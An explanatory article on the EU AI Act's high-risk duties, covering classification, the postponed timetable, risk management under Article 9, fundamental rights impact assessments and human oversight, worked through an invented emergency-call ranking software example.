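# The EU AI Act's duties on risk assessment, human oversight, logging and monitoring, and what they leave open on liability

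## What the Act regulates, who must comply and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It governs the sale and use of AI systems in all 27 member states and, like every EU regulation, binds companies directly. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages, and the heaviest have not started yet.

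How strict the rules are depends mostly on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal, but the companies that build and use them must meet a long list of duties. For some other systems the only duty is openness, so people who chat with a machine must be able to know that it is one. Most AI systems fall into none of these groups, and the Act changes little for them.

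The Act's duties to assess risks, provide for human oversight, keep logs, monitor a system after release and report serious incidents apply to high-risk AI systems. A company therefore has to know whether its system is high-risk, which role the company has under the Act, and when its duties begin.

### Safety duties and compensation

The Act follows the pattern of European product safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. A manufacturer has to make its product safe, and document how it did so, before the first sale, and then monitor the product once customers use it. Authorities can inspect, order corrections, pull the product from the market and impose fines. They don't have to show that anyone was harmed, because a company that skips its risk assessment has already broken the law.

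An injury does not by itself entitle the victim to anything under the Act, which contains no right to damages. The European Union left compensation to other law. Under recital 9, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, rights and remedies under existing EU law, including compensation for defective products, "remain unaffected and fully applicable". The recital refers to the 1985 Product Liability Directive, but a revised directive replaces it for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

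In an invented example, a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a regional dispatch centre uses the ranking to decide which calls its staff deal with first. The software is not a medical device, and the company first sells it on 3 January 2028. It handles 100,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 are life-threatening, and it initially ranks 100 of those 2,000 as non-urgent. Those 100 calls are 5 percent of the life-threatening calls but only 0.1 percent of all calls, so the failure rate looks much lower when measured against all calls.

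Suppose one of the 100 callers dies waiting for an ambulance. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority (the national authority that checks products on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal) can examine whether the company had assessed the danger of a wrong ranking and done enough about it. If not, the authority can order changes and seek a fine. Any fine goes to public funds, and the family gets nothing from that procedure.

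To get compensation, the family has to bring its own claim. Under product liability, a manufacturer must compensate for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The family would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect led to the death. Under fault liability, the family must show that somebody acted wrongfully and that this caused damage. Fault liability is largely a matter of national law, and it can apply to those who manufactured nothing, such as a dispatch centre that left one exhausted operator to check the rankings on New Year's Eve. The revised Product Liability Directive (European Union, 2024) left such national claims in place. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make them easier to prove, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025.

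Whether a company complied with the Act therefore does not determine whether it owes damages. The software company may have met every duty in the Act and still owe damages because its product was defective. It may also owe a fine for failing to keep its documentation for years, even though nobody has a claim against it because nobody was harmed.

### Providers, deployers, systems and models

Most of the duties fall on two roles defined in *Article 3* of the Act (European Commission online edition). A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider, the dispatch centre is the deployer, and the caller has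 neither role.

A provider in California that sells in the EU has the same duties as one in Lyon. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a hospital group writes its own triage software and runs it under its own name. A deployer can also become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on a high-risk system that someone else built.

The Act also distinguishes systems from models. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component that does the inferring, and it becomes a system once somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The call-ranking software is a system. If the company built it around a large language model from an AI laboratory, that component is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many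 systems. A chatbot is a general-purpose AI system because it runs on such a model and people can use it for many purposes.

Under the Act, only AI systems can be classed as high-risk, not general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025, however customers later use the models.

The classification of a system depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act distinguishes this from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Since the provider writes these documents, it has considerable influence over how its system is classified and a clear incentive to understate what the system is for.

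The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit that influence. A provider could not avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote them. The Commission also considers high-risk uses intended when a provider presents its product as good for nearly anything and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the company in the example called its software a general call-sorting tool but advertised it to ambulance services, the software would still be high-risk.

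### How a system comes to be high-risk

One route to high-risk status depends on the EU product laws listed in Annex I to the Act. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

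In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act and tightened the test for a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar aims does not qualify. But an exception undoes much of this tightening, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. Software that shortens the waiting time for a lift is therefore excluded unless a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. The new wording does not specify how probable the danger has to be.

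The Act's duties apply directly only if the product belongs to Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the equivalent requirements come through the sector's own legislation. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the manufacturer of an industrial robot with an AI safety component will have its duties set by the EU's Machinery Regulation. That regulation does not yet contain all of them. The Commission still has to add the rest, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where the sector's law can take precedence over some of the Act's duties because it already protects people at least as well.

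Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk on the basis of its use alone if that use is listed in Annex III. The list spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 5(d), under essential services, covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and ambulances. The software in the example falls under this point. The product route does not apply because the software is not a medical device.

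Except for certain biometric systems, no outside body examines an Annex III system before it goes on sale. The provider itself carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a human has already completed, detect patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never qualify. Here too, the provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form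 in 2026 but kept the duty to register.

The company in the example might claim this exemption by arguing that the ranking only prepares a decision that a human dispatcher then makes. That argument looks weak, because the order of the queue determines who waits, and waiting is dangerous for a caller with a life-threatening condition.

The Commission may add uses to the list in Annex III and must review the list every year. It published its first review on 22 May 2026 and found no immediate need for changes, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

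### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready in time, and the EU's lawmakers gave this as their reason for postponing the dates by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The table takes the new dates from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

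| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own date |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
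| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance of older AI components in the EU's own large IT systems |

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from everything in the Act except the bans, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 to the amendments extends this exemption from individual copies to the whole type and model. If a company lawfully sold one copy before the date, it can keep selling identical copies without new certification as long as it doesn't change the design.

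The company in the example missed this exemption by about a month. It made its first sale on 3 January 2028, after the cutoff of 2 December 2027, so the duties apply to every copy. If it had sold a single copy on 1 December 2027, it could have kept selling the same version to private ambulance firms indefinitely without meeting the duties. For versions intended for public authorities, the most likely customers for such software, providers and deployers would still have had to comply by 2 August 2030.

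The rule encourages companies to launch early and then leave the design alone, even though redesign is often how they fix faults in software. It is also unclear how much they may change the design. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An older system may never have gone through that assessment, in which case there is nothing to compare the change with.

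The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved. Chapter IX, which contains the duties to monitor a system after release (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73), kept the general date. On a literal reading, providers have therefore had to report deaths and other serious incidents since 2 August 2026, well over a year before they have to assess risks or keep logs. The European Union's *Article 73*, in an unofficial online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gives the August 2026 date.

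Latvia's central bank takes the opposite view in Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, where incident reporting starts at the same time as the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), but that was ten months before the postponement became law.

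Latvijas Banka is probably right. Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, does not apply until the later dates. Article 111(2) leads to the same result, because it exempts older systems from the whole Act except the bans, and any Annex III system on sale before December 2027 counts as an older system. So Article 73 may well already apply without yet binding any provider. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which would be a strange deadline if companies had needed those plans in 2026. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively. The answer does not affect the emergency-call software, which is first sold after the later date for Annex III.

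### Standards and guidelines

The Act's requirements are general, and companies are waiting for technical standards to fill in the detail. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance once it has been cited in the EU's Official Journal; publication alone is not enough. The standards are late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a note that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

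A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but it must then defend its own reading of the requirements. Certain laws in Annex I let a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards throughout. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI. Until such standards or specifications exist, the option is unavailable for those products.

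The guidelines on classification are closer to completion. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026 and, as FPF reported, took comments until 23 July. It plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's blog post. The draft was still the current version in early December. The final guidelines will not be binding either, but market surveillance authorities are likely to start from them, so a provider that classifies its system differently would be wise to record its reasons.

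## Assessing and reducing risks

Once a provider knows that its system is high-risk, it must find out how the system could harm people and reduce those risks. *Article 9* of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires a "risk management system", a documented process that the provider plans in advance and repeats for as long as the AI system exists.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 covers harm to health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and asylum. It does not cover the provider's own losses. If the emergency-call software could rank a heart attack as non-urgent, the assessment should include the danger to the caller, but not the provider's risk of a ruinous lawsuit.

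### The steps in Article 9

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that arise when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, the provider adds any risks it finds in the data it collects on the system in use. It adopts measures against these risks and judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. It must judge this for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because hazards that are tolerable individually can together make a system too dangerous.

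Article 9(2) requires measures only against the risks of intended use. Read alone, it would let a provider estimate the risks of misuse and then do nothing about them. But Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all of paragraph 2, including those of misuse, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording of Article 9(2).

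The provider must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible, and cannot substitute a warning in the manual for a feasible redesign. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds controls that limit the damage. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The company in the example could start by training its software on more recordings of callers who whisper or struggle for breath. As a control, it could have the software pass any call that has waited three minutes to a human, whatever the call's rank. It would then tell the dispatch centre how often the software still fails and on what kinds of calls.

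When choosing measures, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will use the system. A control that depends on an alert expert does little good in an emergency call centre with one exhausted operator. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. For example, a seven-year-old who calls about an unconscious parent may use words that rarely appear in the training data.

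The provider must test the system before it goes on sale and may also test it under real-world conditions. Under Article 9(8), the provider must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing; otherwise it could choose a threshold that the results already meet. For the call software, the metric could be the share of life-threatening calls that it ranks as non-urgent, and the threshold a maximum of 2.5 percent.

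Makers of medical devices and some other products already have to manage risks under other EU laws, and they may combine that process with the one the AI Act requires. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), require the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine them. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 9, in favour of a product's own legislation.

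### Which risks and misuses count

Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the provider could have expected it, whether or not the user behaved badly. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), includes the behaviour of all relevant types of users and states that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Recital 65 of the Act refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" in light of the system's characteristics and use.

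Suppose the software company intends its ranking only to set the order in which staff take calls. On a busy night, a centre might stop answering the lowest-ranked calls altogether. That is misuse, but anyone who has seen an overloaded call centre could predict it. The company could also predict that a centre will feed text messages into software built for speech, if the software accepts them. The company could not reasonably be expected to foresee an operator using the rankings to run a betting pool.

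Reasonably foreseeable misuse excludes uses that a reasonable investigation would not have revealed, but the Act does not specify how hard the provider must look. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered foreseeable risks in general, and lawmakers later added the word "reasonably". After a death, almost any cause looks foreseeable, so a provider has good reason to keep a dated record of the misuses it considered and why it dismissed some of them. What counts as foreseeable also changes as the provider learns more. Once one centre reports that it drops low-ranked calls, the provider knows of the risk for every customer. Under Recital 65, however, providers should not have to give the system additional training specifically to address foreseeable misuse. Identifying foreseeable misuse is much harder for general-purpose systems, because they have no single intended purpose.

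Article 9(3) narrows the task further, to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. If the region has too few ambulances, callers may die however well the software ranks them, and Article 9 does not require the provider to address that shortage. The limit excludes less than it seems to, because providing information counts as a way to reduce risk. The provider can still warn the centre that a certain setting will label more calls urgent than its crews can reach.

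Read literally, the paragraph would let a provider leave a grave defect out of the risk assessment because neither design nor information could mitigate it. The provider would not even have to count the defect when judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. It makes more sense to read the limit as excluding dangers that originate outside the system, such as the ambulance shortage. In any case, the provider can describe almost any defect to its customers, which brings the risk back within Article 9.

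### Choosing an alarm threshold

The emergency-call software scores each call by how likely it is to be life-threatening and marks it as urgent if the score exceeds a threshold. At the original threshold, it misses 100 of the 2,000 life-threatening calls a year and raises 3,000 false alarms. The company can lower the threshold, which cuts the missed calls to 40 but increases the false alarms to 8,000.

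| Per year, out of 100,000 calls | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls ranked as non-urgent | 100 | 40 |
| Share of life-threatening calls missed | 5% | 2% |
| Other calls ranked as urgent (false alarms) | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| All calls ranked as urgent | 4,900 | 9,960 |
| Share of urgent-ranked calls that are life-threatening | 39% | 20% |
| Share of all calls ranked correctly | 96.9% | 92.0% |

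With the lower threshold, the software catches 60 more life-threatening calls but raises 5,000 more false alarms, or about 83 for each additional call caught. Its overall accuracy falls, so a company that had chosen accuracy as its metric would have kept the higher threshold, which misses more than twice as many life-threatening calls.

The lower threshold may not be safer. Suppose that ranking a life-threatening call as non-urgent raises the caller's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Catching 60 more of these calls then saves about six lives a year. But the lower threshold also doubles the urgent queue, so real emergencies wait behind false alarms. If the delay raises the risk of death by only 0.3 percentage points for each of the 1,960 life-threatening calls that the software ranks correctly, it causes about six deaths a year, which cancels the gain. A centre may avoid this delay if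 it has spare staff. The company therefore needs data on waiting times as well as on its own software, and it has to tell customers how many staff the lower threshold requires.

To defend its choice, the company needs a record of how it made it. The record should contain the metrics and limits set before testing, the test data and the results, including results for different groups of callers. It should also cover the alternatives, such as other thresholds or a second check of low-ranked calls, and explain why the company rejected them. The company should also record its estimate of the harm from false alarms, its criterion for an acceptable residual risk, who approved the decision and which findings would reopen it. Under Recital 65, providers should document and explain their choices and, where relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders, which here would mean dispatchers and emergency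 doctors.

Much of this belongs in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, which must enable the authorities to assess whether the system complies. Small and medium-sized companies may provide this documentation in a simplified form, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this option to somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps). The documentation may also become evidence if a caller's family later sues.

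The Act gives no figure for acceptable missed calls, so the company still cannot look up whether 40 is too many. "As far as technically feasible" cannot mean that it must minimise this number alone. It is technically feasible to bring missed calls down to zero by ranking every call as urgent, but that would make the ranking useless. Under Article 9(4), the company must find an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, so it has to weigh the risks against one another.

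### What makes a residual risk acceptable

Lawyers disagree on how much a provider must spend to reduce a risk. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann interprets Article 9(5) according to the safety-regulation principle "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Others favour an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a measure is necessary only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a better speech-recognition component costs €500,000 a year and prevents harm worth €400,000. The cost-benefit test would not require the component, but Teichmann's reading would, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

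The history of the text does not fully support either side. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) objected that any duty to make risks acceptable has to take account of what is reasonable in all the circumstances. Lawmakers softened the wording to "as far as technically feasible" but did not adopt the European Parliament's proposal for an explicit test of reasonableness. The final wording on design does not mention cost. A provider that rejects a feasible redesign purely because of its price therefore takes a legal risk, although it could argue that words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" allow it to consider cost. No court has decided the point, since the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

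The draft standard fills part of the gap. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. CEN and CENELEC released the draft for comment in May 2026. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, lists a public consultation from 11 September to 11 November. Following the draft does not yet create a presumption of compliance.

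The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and it makes management responsible for the policy behind them. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard even if one tolerated a miss rate of 5 percent and the other only 2 percent.

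The draft offers an external benchmark, because providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. CEN-CENELEC define this as what is currently accepted as good practice, which need not include experimental research. If most emergency-call software on the market missed 2 percent of life-threatening calls, the provider of a new product would find it hard to justify missing 5 percent. The benchmark is of little use for a new kind of system with no competitors.

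### Whether harms to rights can be scored

The 40 calls that the software still misses may not be spread evenly among callers. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 life-threatening calls come from people who speak the local language poorly, and the software misses 20 of them. The miss rate is then 10 percent for this group and about 1.1 percent (20 out of 1,800) for everyone else, although the overall rate is 2 percent. The provider has to assess this ninefold difference as a possible case of discrimination as well as a danger to health.

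There is a good case for treating such a harm like any other hazard. Article 9 lists fundamental rights next to health and safety and prescribes one procedure for all of them, including tests against numerical thresholds. Teichmann reads the Act as putting risks to rights on a par with safety risks. Measurement also reveals problems that well-meaning people miss. Without separate miss rates, for example, the company might not have noticed that foreign callers fared worse. And if a company has to set a limit for the difference between groups, it is easier to tell when it has failed than if it only makes a general promise of fairness.

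Critics think this method does not suit rights. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, wrote that the original proposal's risks were violations of human rights, which are difficult to quantify, rather than scientifically measurable threats of physical harm. It is unclear how to score the severity of an unfair asylum decision, or how many privacy breaches equal one. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes accepting a residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that mixing product safety with rights protection may deliver too little of both.

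The deeper objection is that a safety engineer may accept a small danger to a few people for a large benefit to many, while rights exist partly to protect individuals from such trade-offs. Under the Charter, an interference with a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. An interference with no legal basis fails this test even if it is unlikely to occur. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) adds, in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that companies can assess risks to rights but only courts can decide whether a violation has occurred.

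The critics are right about how to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but wrong about measurement. Counting is the only practical way to discover that one group has nine times the miss rate of another. But the company cannot justify that difference by saying that total deaths have fallen. A sensible provider would measure what it can, check separately whether the law permits the result, and only then weigh the remaining risks against the benefits. Even then, as Teichmann points out, the Act sets no numerical limits for bias or loss of privacy, and weighing them requires political and ethical judgment.

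The draft standard comes from the product-safety tradition, but it treats rights differently from other hazards. CEN-CENELEC devote an annex to them, with one part on how protection varies between rights and another on criteria for accepting interferences. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but imposes no requirements, so a provider could comply with the standard without following the annex.

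### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

A provider can assess its software for a typical customer, but it does not know every region's callers, staff and habits. Some deployers must therefore carry out their own fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, if they use a system listed in Annex III for anything other than critical infrastructure. It also applies to deployers that use AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that screens job applicants with high-risk software is exempt if it provides no public services.

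The dispatch centre in the example must do the assessment because it is a public body. It must describe how it will use the software, for how long and how often, and which groups of people this is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, using the information from the provider, and explain how human oversight will work. It must state what it will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible internally and how people can complain. If the region fills with foreign tourists every August, the assessment should include the tenfold increase in callers who speak the language poorly.

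The centre may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one carried out by the provider, but it must update anything that has changed. It notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. According to FRA, a summary also goes into the public EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

An important weakness of Article 27 compared with Article 9 is that the deployer has to describe the risks but does not have to judge whether they are acceptable. It also does not need the authority's permission or have to wait for a reply. A centre could report a serious risk of discrimination, describe a complaints procedure and start using the software the next day without breaching Article 27, although it might breach other laws.

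The 2026 amendments simplified the paperwork. Many deployers already have to do a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before particularly risky uses of personal data. Under the original wording, the new assessment had to "complement" it. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems, must also provide a questionnaire template that supports such references. FRA was helping to develop the template in December 2025.

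Reusing a data protection assessment saves duplicate work, and deployers still have to cover every element of Article 27. But data protection is the part organisations already know best. An assessment of personal data may barely address an emergency caller's most important interest, which is getting an ambulance in time. The more a deployer copies from that assessment, the more easily it can overlook this interest.

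### How organisations assess risks in practice

There is little evidence on actual assessments, and the most detailed comes from the same FRA report. Researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups and interviews.

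None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also examined bias. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, nor did anyone in law enforcement mention the presumption of innocence. One organisation that used AI to search for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin treated respect for the right to asylum as one of its "unspoken premises". A provider in the employment field held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data, and said these worked as a risk management system, though nobody called them that. Another provider had not developed guidelines on rights because its customers were not interested enough.

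Some findings were more encouraging. An education provider used a structured method that it aligned with data protection law and the AI Act. More interviewees were aware of discrimination than in FRA's 2020 findings. But awareness did not necessarily lead to better assessments. One deployer measured gender and age bias in an employment system but introduced no new processes or policies afterwards.

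These results show where organisations stood before the duties applied, when many interviewees were still waiting for guidance, so they do not measure compliance. Nor can 38 interviews show how common a practice is across the EU. Still, the organisations were already building or using AI in sensitive areas, and because the law relies heavily on self-assessment, it depends on them recognising risks that many had never considered. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

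The findings also help to recognise a weak assessment. Suppose the software company's file said only: "Accuracy 96.9 percent. Risk of incorrect ranking low. A trained operator reviews every ranking. Data protection assessment completed." The accuracy figure is correct, but a reader cannot tell from it that the software misses one in twenty life-threatening calls, or which callers are affected. "Low" means nothing without a criterion that the company set before the test. The file lists no design changes, although design has to come before other measures, and it covers no fundamental right except data protection. An inspector could also ask for a decision that the company changed because of the assessment. If the company cannot name a threshold, a feature or a customer that it reconsidered, it probably wrote the assessment after making its decisions.

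There is particular reason to doubt the sentence about the operator. FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, although people tend to trust a system's output too much. The centre handles 100,000 calls a year, or about 274 a day. If a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing every call would take almost 14 hours a day, and the file should show who has time to do it.

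## Designing and staffing human oversight

A dispatcher can correct a wrong ranking only if the software shows her enough information to question it and her employer gives her time to act. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for building the means of oversight into the system and writing the instructions, while the deployer, here her employer, is responsible for choosing, training and supporting the people who oversee it.

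### What the provider has to build

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the example, a button that moves a call to the top of the queue is a built-in measure, while a rule that a second dispatcher listens to every low-ranked call from a child is a measure for the centre to carry out.

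Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseers must be able to do.

| Ability | In the emergency-call example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the software misses 2 percent of life-threatening calls, and 10 percent of those from people who speak the language poorly |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias) | Remember that a low rank does not prove that the caller is safe |
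| Interpret the output correctly | Know that the score expresses the probability of a threat to life, not how long the caller can wait |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Move a call up the queue without asking a supervisor |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch to answering calls in order of arrival |

The provider must enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on human oversight and contract penalties, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. The wording supports this reading, since nothing in Article 14(4) obliges anyone to look at each ranking. The provider therefore has to work out from the risks how much human attention the system needs. *Recital 73*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition, adds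 that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. The system should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

The instructions for use contain much of this information. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 13*, they must state the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it, and the foreseeable uses that could endanger people. They must also describe the oversight measures and help the deployer interpret the output. The provider has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". It is clearly appropriate in the example, because a dispatcher who knows only the overall miss rate of 2 percent has no reason to be more suspicious of a low rank when the caller has poor language skills.

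### Two people for remote biometric identification

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and they judge independently, about one false match in a hundred gets past both. If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. Recital 73 allows the two to work for the same organisation and allows one of them to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatically logging each verification can be enough, so the rule need not cause much delay.

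The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology. The rule does not apply at all to the emergency-call software, so one competent dispatcher may be enough there.

### Whom the deployer appoints

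Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the dispatch centre, competence includes recognising a heart attack from a confused description. Training has to cover this software's faults, and authority means that a dispatcher can override a ranking without first having to justify it to a manager. Support includes colleagues, breaks and a workload that leaves time to listen. The centre must also follow the provider's instructions, but it can decide how to organise its own staff to carry out the oversight measures.

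*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a paper based on design workshops, distinguishes overseers who are experts in the field from those trained to detect AI failures. A dispatch centre could use both, with experienced dispatchers judging individual calls and an analyst looking for patterns across thousands of them. The paper also warns that automation can erode people's skills. A dispatcher who has worked only with ranked calls for three years may no longer be good at ranking them herself, which she would have to do if the software stopped.

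Many companies have little evidence of human oversight to show an inspector. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves compliance with Article 26(2). A chart can show who is in charge, but the centre would also need training records, written authority to override and rosters showing enough people on shift.

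The 2026 amendments changed a related duty that applies to all AI systems. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. To spare smaller companies a burden, lawmakers now require them only to "take measures to support" its development, and the European Union specified that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Article 26(2) is unchanged, and *Recital 91*, in ai-act-law.eu's online edition, still includes an adequate level of AI literacy in an overseer's competence. An office that uses a chatbot to draft minutes can therefore meet its literacy duty by offering staff a course, but a dispatch centre cannot put someone in charge of the rankings who learned nothing from one.

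The amendments could also change providers' duties for some products. The Commission's new power to limit duties that overlap with product legislation covers Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 26. A medical device maker might therefore follow its own sector's rules on oversight, while a hospital using the device would still have to appoint competent people to oversee it under the AI Act.

### Approving, sampling or stopping

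The Act leaves open whether a person should approve every output, review some or only have the power to stop the system. The best arrangement depends on how many decisions the system makes, how fast it makes them and how much damage a single error does.

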